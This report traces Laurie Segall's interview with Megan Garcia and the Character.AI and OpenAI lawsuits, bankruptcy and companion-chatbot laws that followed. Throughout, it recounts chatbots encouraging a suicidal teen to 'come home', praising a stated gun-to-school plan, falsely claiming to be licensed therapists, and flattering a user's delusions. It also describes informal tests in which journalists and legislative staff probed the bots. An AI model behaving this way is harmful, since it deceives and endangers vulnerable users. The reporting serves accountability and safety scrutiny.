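# Laurie Segall's Character.AI reporting and the lawsuits, hearings and laws that followed

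## October 2024: Segall's interview with Megan Garcia

In October 2024 the American technology journalist Laurie Segall published a long interview with Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. For about ten months before his death, Setzer had talked to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional, famous or stock characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google the same week the interview came out. Other families then sued Character.AI and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Senate held a hearing in September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry, and several states passed laws on companion chatbots, which are built to maintain a personal relationship with the user.

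Segall's interview came near the start of this sequence, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Garcia's lawsuit and a long New York Times article about the same death. The interview appeared within a day or so of both, and Garcia was a main source for all three.

Segall began covering technology for CNN in 2009 and eventually became its senior technology correspondent. In 2017 she made a documentary series for the network, *Mostly Human*, about technology's role in sex, love and death. She left in 2019 to co-found a studio, which was renamed Mostly Human Media in 2023. Early episodes of its first podcast dealt with dating bots and artificial empathy, so she had first covered emotional attachment to software years before she met Garcia.

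### Character.AI and Setzer's use of it

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas started Character.AI after leaving Google, where they had led work on Meena, a humanlike chatbot that the company declined to release. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), a New York Times Magazine article that draws on accounts from former Google employees, reports that one reason was concern about suicide. The engineers could fix the bot's answers to explicit questions about suicide, but people in despair often speak in hints and metaphors, and it was much harder to get a model to respond to those as a person would.

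Character.AI users picked a character from a huge catalogue or created one from a name, a picture and written instructions. Every character ran on the same large language model, a program that writes replies by predicting likely next words from the conversation so far. The instructions had fairly limited control over those replies. Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain gave an example in *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), an advocacy nonprofit that advised her on the case. She said her side had created characters with explicit instructions to avoid anything sexual, and within minutes the bots were producing sexual content anyway.

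While users waited for a reply, the screen showed three dots, as if someone were typing. A small notice reminded them that the characters made everything up. Users could rewrite a bot's reply, which then carried an "edited" tag. The New York Times columnist Roose (2024), in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, reported an audience of more than 20 million people. The minimum age in the United States was 13, and Roose found no parental controls and no safety features specific to minors.

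Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, soon after turning 14. By Barron's account, he tried many characters at first. Some of the chats turned sexual, and he wrote to a "therapist" character that nobody loved him. By summer he was talking mostly to a bot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, which another user had created. He quit basketball, and at the end of August he received his first demerit at school, for falling asleep in class after a very long session the day before. He began paying $9.99 a month for faster replies, using money his parents had given him for snacks. His parents had his passcode and searched his phone, but they had never heard of Character.AI, so they looked through his social media instead.

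It is unclear whether Garcia's son took the bot for a person. Roose wrote that he knew it was software. In a Fortune article, *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old's suicide, mom's lawsuit alleges*, Greenfield (2024) reports that Garcia remembered asking him whom he was talking to. He answered that it was just an AI bot, and she felt relieved. Yet in his journal he wrote of Daenerys as someone who loved him and was waiting for him, and of "shifting" to her world. He may have thought of the bot as both software and a person, or thought of it differently at different times.

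The bots responded inconsistently when Setzer raised suicide, and Barron published the fullest account of these chats. In September 2023 Setzer told a different therapist character, "Are-you-feeling-okay", that he was thinking of ending his life. The bot asked him not to and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. He replied that it didn't understand. That winter the Daenerys bot tried to dissuade him when he used words like "suicide", but urged him to hurry when he wrote of "coming home" to her. In their last exchange, on 28 February 2024, he asked what she would say if he came home right now, and the bot told him to.

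Barron's explanation is that the model's output depended heavily on the exact wording of its input. A plea to come home is an ordinary line in a story about parted lovers, and the model continued the story. Much the same weakness had worried the Meena team at Google.

Garcia's lawyers give a harsher summary. On its page about the case, Tech Justice Law describes a system that set off no meaningful safeguards and kept steering the conversation back to suicide. There is support for part of this. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes screenshots from the complaint in which the bot asks Setzer whether he had actually been considering suicide and promises not to love him any less. The question could be read as prodding or as concern. The lawyers seem to be right about safeguards. The hotline suggestion was a line of dialogue from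 one character, and Roose reported that the app's own pop-up with a crisis number was not yet active in February 2024. But the summary leaves out that the bot also tried to dissuade Setzer, which Jain acknowledged on CHT's podcast. She also said that none of the lawyers disputed that other things in his life may have played a part. He had a childhood diagnosis of mild Asperger's syndrome and, in his last months, new diagnoses of anxiety and a mood disorder.

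Character.AI's head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, raised a separate objection in CBS News's *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, saying that Setzer had used the edit function to write the most sexually graphic replies himself. Roose also reported the company's finding, but added that most of the messages carried no edits and that he could recreate many similar conversations on his own account. The company did not claim that Setzer had written the lines about coming home.

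### How Segall made the piece

Garcia found her lawyers before she met Segall. About two months after her son's death, she emailed Jain, who directs the litigation group Tech Justice Law Project. Jain recalled knowing within minutes that this was "the case that we had been expecting for a long time". Soon after Jain took the case, Garcia phoned her in shock because chatbots of her dead son had appeared on Character.AI, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm, joined as co-counsel, and CHT served as an expert consultant.

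The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) introduced Segall to Garcia. In Mostly Human's *AI Wants to Be Your Friend. That's the Problem* (2026), a May 2026 podcast episode with CHT co-founder Tristan Harris, Segall said his team had "introduced us to a woman named Megan" and dated this to October 2024. But according to *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), CHT's page for its own release of the interview, she had already been following the case for months by then, so one of the two accounts is imprecise about the date. Segall read through the transcripts of Setzer's chats and interviewed Garcia in her company's office that October.

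Segall and her team also tried the app. When they told a "psychologist" character that they knew it was not real, it kept insisting it was a licensed therapist, even though the notice about made-up answers was at the bottom of the same screen. Segall then told a "school bully" character that she was thinking of bringing a gun to school. The bot discouraged her at first, but she recalled that after about four more messages it was calling her brave. Her explanation was that such systems are built to go in whatever direction the user wants.

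These tests are informal evidence. An adult was pushing the bots to see what would happen, and Segall gave no count of how many conversations ended well, so the tests show that the app could produce such replies but not how often it did. Still, other people got similar results. Jain described therapist bots that claimed doctorates and insisted they were human. Roose held chats about depression and self-harm without setting off any safety message, which matches what Segall told CBS News about her own attempts. The bully's drift from discouragement to approval also resembles the Daenerys chats, though Setzer got encouragement by changing his words, while Segall seems to have simply kept going.

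The interview became the first episode of *Dear Tomorrow*, Segall's new YouTube show. On 24 October the Center for Humane Technology released it in full on its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, together with a conversation between Segall and Aza Raskin, one of the center's founders. In the show notes, the center linked to the *Dear Tomorrow* episode and credited it to Mostly Human Media.

### Who credited the interview

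A day before CHT's release, Axios gave the clearest credit to Segall's company, Mostly Human Media, as the source of the news. *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024) opens with an attribution to the company. In an editor's note, Axios explains that it corrected the story to say that Mostly Human Media reported the news of the suit.

Roose's article, published the same day, gives a different account. He had interviewed Garcia in Segall's office, where Segall was also interviewing her for *Dear Tomorrow*. He describes Segall's interview as part of a "news media tour" that coincided with the lawsuit. He names Segall and her show in one sentence and draws the rest of the article from Garcia, court papers, the journal, the chat logs and his own reporting on the company.

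CBS News also interviewed Garcia, for *CBS Mornings*. Its written story quotes Segall at some length as an expert on what Character.AI is and how its bots behave, but does not mention that she had interviewed Garcia too. People's *Why Grieving Family Went Public with Teen's Addiction to AI Bot*, a later exclusive with Garcia, does not name Segall.

Coverage further removed from the interview mostly credited the larger outlets. *Lawsuit Says Boy, 14, Who Killed Himself Was In Love* (2024), from the Los Angeles radio station KFI AM 640, and Sawyer's *Teenager commits suicide after falling in love* (2024) both cite The New York Times. Greenfield credits CNN and Roose's podcast. In the Philippines, PhilStar Life's *Mother sues AI chatbot maker over teen son's death* (2024) uses Garcia's words from *CBS Mornings*. Das's *In a first, parent sues AI chatbot Character.AI* (2024), written for the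 Indian site Firstpost, covers nearly the same points as the Axios story, including the users who found a way to recreate the Daenerys bot, but omits the credit to Mostly Human Media.

Segall's online encyclopedia biography credits her segment with bringing international attention to chatbot addiction, citing Roose's article and two others, from People and The Jerusalem Post. Roose's article doesn't support the claim, because it describes Segall's interview as part of a media tour that Garcia's side had timed to the lawsuit. The other two have headlines about a mother suing, and the standfirst of The Jerusalem Post's *Mother sues AI company after 14-year-old son commits suicide* is based on the mother's claims. Attention did become international within two days. Segall contributed to it, and the Axios credit is better evidence of that than anything the biography cites, but the foreign stories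 that name their sources trace back to The New York Times and CBS.

### CHT and Segall's independence

Advocacy groups and lawyers often bring cases to reporters, and an introduction from an interested party does not discredit a story. Roose disclosed that his article came out of the same media tour. He also wrote that "a bit of a doom-industrial complex" was forming around AI and social media, and noted that critics saw some of this work as moral panic or a cash grab by lawyers. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, answered that Character.AI was a defective product and compared its release to putting asbestos fibers in the streets.

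Besides making an introduction, CHT published Segall's interview on its own channel while it was advising the lawyers for Setzer's mother. In its written description of the episode, CHT states as fact that chatbots "abused and manipulated" Setzer and does not mention its role in the lawsuit. The lawyers disclosed that role in their press release, the Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, which names CHT for "expert consultation", but someone who came to the interview through the podcast page would have had to look elsewhere to find out. In its *Litigation Case Study*, the Center for Humane Technology lists communications among its contributions to the case, along with technical research and policy, and counts more than 150 news stories by June 2025. Segall's interview also served that communications work, whatever she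 intended.

Segall's connection to Harris and Raskin also predated the case. Harris dates his first conversations with her to around 2013, and she appeared with Raskin in a public discussion, Reboot's *The Future Perceived, The Future Manifested* (2021).

Segall's closeness to the campaign probably matters little for her tests, since anyone with an account could repeat them and Roose in effect did. It matters more for her account of the chat logs. When she retold the story to Harris in 2026, she recalled a manipulative bot that responded to talk of suicide by asking Garcia's son how he would do it. She did not mention that the same bot had tried to talk him out of it, or that another had pointed him to a hotline, though Barron had published both facts more than six months earlier. Her version is close to the plaintiffs'. She may only have been compressing her memory of disturbing material,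 but a reporter less close to the campaign might have been more careful.

The closest thing to a reply is that Segall herself disclosed, on her own show, that CHT had introduced her to Garcia. Garcia also made her own decision to go public. She told People that she had spent months deciding whether to share her son's story, and that she did it so other parents would check their children's phones.

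### A test for later events

Garcia gave several interviews in the same weeks, and her lawsuit was public, so a senator or state legislator who later acted on her story could have learned of it elsewhere. Timing alone therefore cannot show that Segall's interview had an effect.

Readers can check whether the filings, testimony or official statements for each later lawsuit, hearing, inquiry or statute mention Segall's interview, or only Garcia or her lawsuit. A mention of the interview would be real evidence that it reached the people involved, but it wouldn't prove that it influenced them. If only Garcia or her suit is mentioned, the interview may have helped make her known, along with the Times, CBS and the complaint itself, and there is no good way to separate their effects. If neither is mentioned, a claim that the interview had influence needs other support, though people involved may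 still have watched it.

On 23 October 2024, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2024) published a statement by its founder, James Steyer, on the harm that chatbots without guardrails can do to young people. The group presented the statement as a response to Garcia's lawsuit, so this report counts it as a reaction to the suit, not to Segall's interview.

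## December 2024 to December 2026: further lawsuits and the end of Character.AI as a company

Garcia sued under product liability, the branch of law that holds companies responsible for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning. Her lawyers filed the case in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. Barron describes it as the first in any US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death.

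Garcia's theory treats the app as a product, like a car, whose maker owes users a reasonably safe design. She alleged that Character.AI was unsafe for children because its bots posed as people, took part in sexual role-play with minors and fostered dependence, and that the company could have built it differently. In a separate failure-to-warn claim, she argued that the company should have told families about dangers it knew of or should have known of, even if nobody could have made the app safer. Florida law lets a family recover when someone's wrongful act causes a death, so for her wrongful-death claim Garcia had to show that the design or the missing warning caused Setzer's suicide. She asked for damages and for changes to the app.

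Causation would probably have been the hardest thing to prove at trial. Setzer's parents had confiscated his phone a few days before he died, and Garcia told Barron she came to believe he had been grieving for a lost companion. That fits the dependence she alleged, but a defence lawyer could also have pointed to the confiscation as another cause.

The case against Google was less direct. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to Character.AI. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the startup's underlying model, and both founders returned to work at Google. That deal came six months after Setzer's death, so her claim depended on Google having been involved earlier.

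### What the founders knew

A company has to warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about, so the history of Google's Meena chatbot is relevant. According to former Google employees who spoke to Barron anonymously, Meena's head of safety, Romal Thoppilan, wrote a memo on how the model should handle difficult situations, including users who were thinking of suicide. The team made fixes, but the risks in the memo persisted. Shazeer and De Freitas thought management's caution was itself irresponsible. They took Thoppilan with them to Character.AI and released a test version within a year of leaving Google. A former senior engineer there recalled Shazeer saying "I don't care about that. I care about the model" when the engineer asked him how to improve the product.

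This is fairly good evidence that the founders knew a humanlike chatbot could fail a suicidal user, but weaker evidence of what they knew about Character.AI in 2023. The memo concerned an earlier model, and Barron does not report what Thoppilan did about suicide at the new company. Hiring the person who understood the problem best could even suggest they took it seriously. Lawyers for the two founders did not respond to Barron.

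### The First Amendment defence

Parents had brought similar suits before and lost. Barron gives three examples. A couple sued Ozzy Osbourne after their 16-year-old son listened to "Suicide Solution" and killed himself. A mother sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide, and another sued the maker of Mortal Kombat after a friend killed her 13-year-old. It is much harder to show how words or images cause a death than how faulty brakes cause a crash. Media companies also often win before trial by arguing that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects their content.

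Character.AI's lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, made that argument for chatbot output. He argued that the First Amendment protects speech and that people have a right to hear or read it whoever produced it, so the bot doesn't need to be a speaker with rights. Books by dead authors are still speech, even though the dead have no constitutional rights, and courts have upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. He also compared chatbots to video games, which respond to the player and partly generate their content as they go. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected.

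Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told Barron that he sided with the company because he did not want to give the government a basis for shaping what AI models produce. If Congress banned AI output critical of the government, he said, the ban would interfere with his own right to read such arguments. Others who sided with the company worried that legal uncertainty would deter investors.

Garcia's lawyers replied that the output was not speech. Courts had protected games because games communicate ideas, and those ideas had always come from people. Shannon Vallor, an AI ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, called the company's case "absurd" because there is no expressive act behind a character, only probabilities turned into text. Lawrence Solum, who wrote about AI and First Amendment rights as early as 1992, said that chatbots lack the consciousness and autonomy that expressive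 speech requires.

Vallor's and Solum's points are stronger against the idea of a bot as speaker than against Blavin's argument, which is about listeners. But his analogies are also imperfect, because the dead writer and the foreign propagandist both meant something by what they wrote. Volokh's example also differs from Garcia's suit, because a ban on criticism of the government targets a viewpoint, while she wanted damages for a dangerous design. His worry remains, though, since American courts do apply the First Amendment to damages awards.

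Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss on 21 May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would add up to a valid claim. Conway let most of the case go ahead:

- She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that Character.AI's output is speech, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights.
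- She treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expression in the chats.
- She kept Google in the case, both as an alleged maker of a component and as an alleged aider of Character.AI's wrongdoing.
- She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Conway did not rule that chatbot output lacks constitutional protection, and the company could have raised the defence again later. She also did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. Her distinction between design and expression might also have been hard to apply at trial. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but the bot's reply when Setzer wrote of coming home is harder to classify, because Garcia could call it a failed safeguard and the company a line of dialogue.

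### The later suits

On 9 December 2024, about seven weeks after Garcia's suit, two Texas families sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in the Eastern District of Texas. One family alleged that when their 17-year-old son, who has autism, complained about limits on his screen time, a bot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other alleged that the app had exposed their daughter, then 11, to sexual content. Garcia's lawyers also brought this case, on much the same claims, so her suit was evidently the model for it. The shared lawyers and the timing make it plausible, though not certain, that her story prompted the families to come forward.

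The next major case was against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his parents alleged that it became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A different firm, Edelson, led the case, with the Tech Justice Law Project as co-counsel, and shared counsel is again the clearest connection to Garcia.

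Character.AI's bots played characters, and the company could point to its on-screen disclaimer. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and OpenAI can't easily call its answers fiction when it offers them as help and information. But a general assistant also has many ordinary uses that a court can weigh against its risks, and OpenAI can argue that a user used a homework tool for a purpose the company forbids. Character.AI would have struggled to argue this about a teenager who bonded with a bot, since such bonds were much of the app's appeal.

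On 16 September 2025, the day Garcia testified in the Senate, the Social Media Victims Law Center filed three more suits against Character.AI in federal courts, two in Colorado and one in New York. One Colorado case concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who had died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. In the other, parents alleged that bots had drawn their child into sexual conversations. The New York family alleged that their daughter, "Nina", attempted suicide after her mother, who had read about Setzer's death, cut off her access to the app in late 2024.

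The detail about Nina's mother is better evidence of influence than anything in the Texas or Raine cases, because it shows that a parent learned of Setzer's death and acted on the news. It puts the New York suit in the test's middle category, for suits that mention Garcia's story but not Segall's interview. Nina's mother had read about the death, which suggests that her source was an article rather than a video. The Peralta suit is harder to classify. Peralta's family sued almost two years after her death but only eleven months after Garcia sued. That timing is consistent with the family learning from Garcia's case that it could sue, but also with other explanations.

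Garcia's two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California state courts on 6 November 2025. Four concerned people aged 17 to 48 who had died by suicide. The other three plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had fed their delusions. One of them was Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity professional from Wisconsin. Jain's *'Social media on steroids'* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reports that ChatGPT told Irwin he had discovered a theory for bending time. He doubted it repeatedly, but ChatGPT assured him that he had surpassed Galileo, Turing and Einstein. Irwin had asked directly whether the claim was sound, and none of the exchange was role-play. Medical and mental health facilities later held him involuntarily several times. OpenAI called such situations heartbreaking and said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

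In January 2026 Stephanie Gray sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of her son, Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado. The same month Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state lawsuit against Character.AI. The complaint also names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took legal action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

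Jain estimates that around 250 people have contacted her group about chatbot harms since Garcia first wrote to her in May 2024. About 80% are men, and the complaints range from lost sleep and dependence to delusions and suicide. The estimate is probably the broadest sign that Garcia's case led others to come forward, since Garcia was Jain's first client of this kind and the publicity made Jain easy to find. But it does not separate people who had heard of Garcia from people who found Jain through the Raine case or a web search, and it gives no evidence that Segall's reporting played a part.

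### Changes for minors, and the settlement

Character.AI changed its app several times as the lawsuits accumulated. CNN's Clare Duffy reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (Egypt Independent, 2026) that the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources. On 29 October 2025 it announced the largest change, which would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with bots from late November. They could still make one-off stories and videos. The company's stated reasons included recent news reports and questions from regulators, but Segall's interview was a year old by then, so "recent" more likely refers to later coverage.

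The company called these measures "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative than its peers', according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. State attorneys general objected that the limit covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that a later owner could drop it. 404 Media reported that the company also added content filters, age verification and a lot of advertising during 2026.

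In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. A spokesperson told the Bureau that this was a comprehensive settlement of all claims in the families' suits over alleged injuries to minors. The amount is undisclosed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case that October (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

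The trial Conway had set for November 2026 never took place. No jury weighed the Meena memo or decided whether the app's design contributed to Setzer's death. Whether chatbot output is speech never reached an appeals court, whose ruling might have settled the question for other judges. Later plaintiffs can cite Conway's order, but other courts don't have to follow it. The agreement is not an admission that Garcia was right, since companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

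### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or, as here, looks for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the app down if it received no suitable bid. It was more specific in a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), listing its high costs first and then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

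The finances support that order. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing alone, or about $7 million a month, which was more than the $5.3 million it took in from all sources in its best month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal costs had contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

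The lawsuits may have done more damage through investors than through legal fees. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and needed a steady supply of new money. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports from the chief executive's sworn declaration that lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. This doesn't establish whether the company would have found money otherwise. The ban on under-18 chat seems unlikely to be what sank the company, because it brought in $5.3 million in August 2026, well after the ban, though revenue might have grown faster without it.

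### The sale and the states' conditions

Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. That left the app itself, with its users' accounts and conversations. On 14 October attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what they would want from any buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), their conditions on user data included:

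- a chance for all users to delete their data before any sale;
- no training of models on chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to;
- a privacy programme, and advertising opt-outs that work across devices.

They also wanted age checks that don't rely on a self-declared birthday, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers.

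In the same filing, the attorneys general wrote that several states had begun investigating after a 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy, which is plainly Garcia's. This is the clearest official acknowledgement of her influence in all the litigation, though the attorneys general credited the lawsuit and did not mention an interview.

The states had limited success with the court at first. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule their objections to the bidding rules. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract the company then published for buyers contained none of the states' nine conditions. The US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcy cases, did appoint a privacy ombudsman on 18 November. Two days later the states asked Shannon to exclude sensitive data, and models the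 company had trained on it, from the sale. They cited earlier Federal Trade Commission orders that made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data.

By then the company had named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old, as the opening bidder for the app. Shannon approved the bidder on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

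Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023.

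The company says it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to the buyer. That meets part of the states' objection, but only if the company knows which users are under 18. By March 2025, about 2.1 million of its 21.6 million US accounts had a declared age below 18, and the states think it misclassified many more minors as adults. Excluding the accounts also doesn't affect models that may already have been trained on minors' chats. Jones points out that nobody has established whether the company still has Setzer's conversations or whether it trained models on them.

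As of 5 December 2026, neither sale is final. Shannon is due to consider both on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close them around the end of the month. It wants to sell free of existing claims as far as the law allows, so people with claims against the old company would generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. The settled family cases are over. Kentucky's suit also names the two founders, who are not in bankruptcy, and the other states have reserved the right to bring their own enforcement actions.

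## 2025 and 2026: the Senate hearing, the FTC inquiry and state laws

Clyde Vanel, who chairs a technology subcommittee in the New York State Assembly, was the first lawmaker to act. In January 2025 he was drafting a bill to make companies liable when their companion chatbots harm minors. In Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker targets companion chatbots to protect teens*, he cited the Florida and Texas lawsuits against Character.AI and his own research, for which his staff had posed as a 15-year-old on the app. A "Babysitter" character expressed shock at the user's age and then continued a sexual scene. None of the bots encouraged self-harm in these tests.

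Segall had run similar tests three months earlier, but the article does not mention her, and Vanel didn't need her example. The previous year his office had tested several popular chatbots to see whether they would invent facts about elected officials.

On 2 April 2025 two Democratic US senators, Alex Padilla of California and Peter Welch of Vermont, wrote to Character Technologies and two makers of similar apps, Chai Research and Luka, the company behind Replika. They asked what safety measures the companies had, whether any research showed that the measures worked, who was in charge of safety, and what data the companies had used to train their models. The senators worried that users place "unearned trust" in the bots and tell them about suicidal thoughts that the bots are unqualified to discuss. CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids' safety concerns,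 lawsuits* (2025) presents the letter as following from the lawsuits by Garcia and the Texas families. The passages CNN quotes do not name any family, so CNN drew that link itself, though it is probably right.

### California's SB 243

A different Padilla, the state senator Steve Padilla, co-wrote California's companion-chatbot bill, SB 243. Garcia travelled to Sacramento that April to support it. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots* reports that she told a news conference before a committee hearing that a comprehensive framework would eventually be necessary, but that she was grateful to California for laying the groundwork.

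The final statute, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any AI system that gives human-like replies and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or similar business purposes, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice-activated speakers. Some of its duties apply to users of any age:

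- If a reasonable person would take the bot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial.
- The operator may not run the bot at all without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details.
- The operator must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

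When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the bot is AI, then remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must take reasonable measures to stop the bot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The disclosure rules would probably have changed little for Setzer, since he had told his mother he was talking to an AI bot and the app already carried a notice. The crisis referral should have appeared when he wrote openly of suicide. It may not have appeared in his last exchange, when he wrote only of coming home, because the statute does not specify whether a hint counts as expressing suicidal thoughts. Google's engineers had struggled with this problem in Meena. The rule on sexual content also looks narrow. Much of what Garcia complained of was role-play in text, and the rule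 does not seem to cover a bot that acts out a sexual scene in words, without a picture or a direct instruction to the child.

The private right of action may matter more than any of these duties. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute leaves other legal claims intact, so a family can still bring a product liability suit like Garcia's. Most of the duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention start on 1 July 2027.

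### How the bill changed

The stricter version that Garcia supported in April would have required the three-hour reminders for all users. On 4 September, about a week before the final votes, legislators limited the reminders to known minors, replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and added the exemptions for games and speakers. According to the Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), the bill lost some of its support because of these changes.

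The reporting duty also shrank. The April version would have required operators to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. The final text requires them to report only how often they referred someone to a crisis service. This makes the reports less useful, because a high number of referrals could mean that the safeguards work well or that many users are in distress, and the count doesn't show what the chatbot wrote afterward. California's reports won't include figures like the one Matthew Raine gave the Senate, that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in conversations with his son.

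The industry group TechNet and its allies still thought the bill went too far. They argued that the definition took in general-purpose models, and asked whether a bot that runs a mock job interview is meeting a "social need". They also objected that the right to sue would punish trivial faults, such as a glitch that delays a three-hour notice, and wanted only the attorney general to enforce the bill. Their point about the definition seems right, because ChatGPT can plausibly meet it. But a definition that left out ChatGPT would have left out the product in the Raine case. The objection about glitches is weaker, since a plaintiff has to show an injury that resulted from the violation. In April the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the state had a strong interest in preventing suicide but thought the bill too imprecise to satisfy the First Amendment.

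Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the bill after the September amendments, writing that they had reduced it to "little more than value signaling". It objected to the exemptions, the removal of audits and the wait until 2027 for reports. Its best argument was that an operator owes the extra duties only to users it "knows" are minors. A company that asks for a birthday and accepts the answer may therefore owe nothing extra to a child who lies.

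The bill passed anyway, by 59 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

New York had already passed its law as part of the state budget in May 2025, and it took effect that November. Like California's, it requires a suicide protocol and reminders every three hours, but the reminders go to users of every age, a requirement California dropped. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. TechNet had wanted this kind of enforcement in California.

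The footnoted floor analysis of SB 243 helps show who influenced the bill. It describes four cases: the Texas teenager, a Belgian man who died in 2023 after long conversations with a bot called Eliza, Setzer, and a Southern California teenager who had used ChatGPT. For Setzer's death, it mentions the lawsuit and cites Roose's New York Times article. Padilla's statement of why the bill was necessary refers to "a teenager in Florida". The analysis does not name Segall. Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death and her trip to Sacramento clearly influenced the law.

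### The Federal Trade Commission's study

On 10 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. A 6(b) order requires a company to answer questions for a study and does not accuse it of breaking the law. The FTC (2025) asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, how they enforce their age limits, and what they do with personal information from chats. All three commissioners voted for the orders. The trade site PPC Land reports that the companies had 45 days to answer.

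The FTC's press release does not mention Garcia, her lawsuit or Segall. The general reason it gives for the inquiry is that chatbots that behave like a friend or confidant may lead children to trust them. The commissioners very likely knew about the lawsuits, since the Raines had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier to wide publicity. But crediting Segall's interview with prompting the inquiry would require other evidence.

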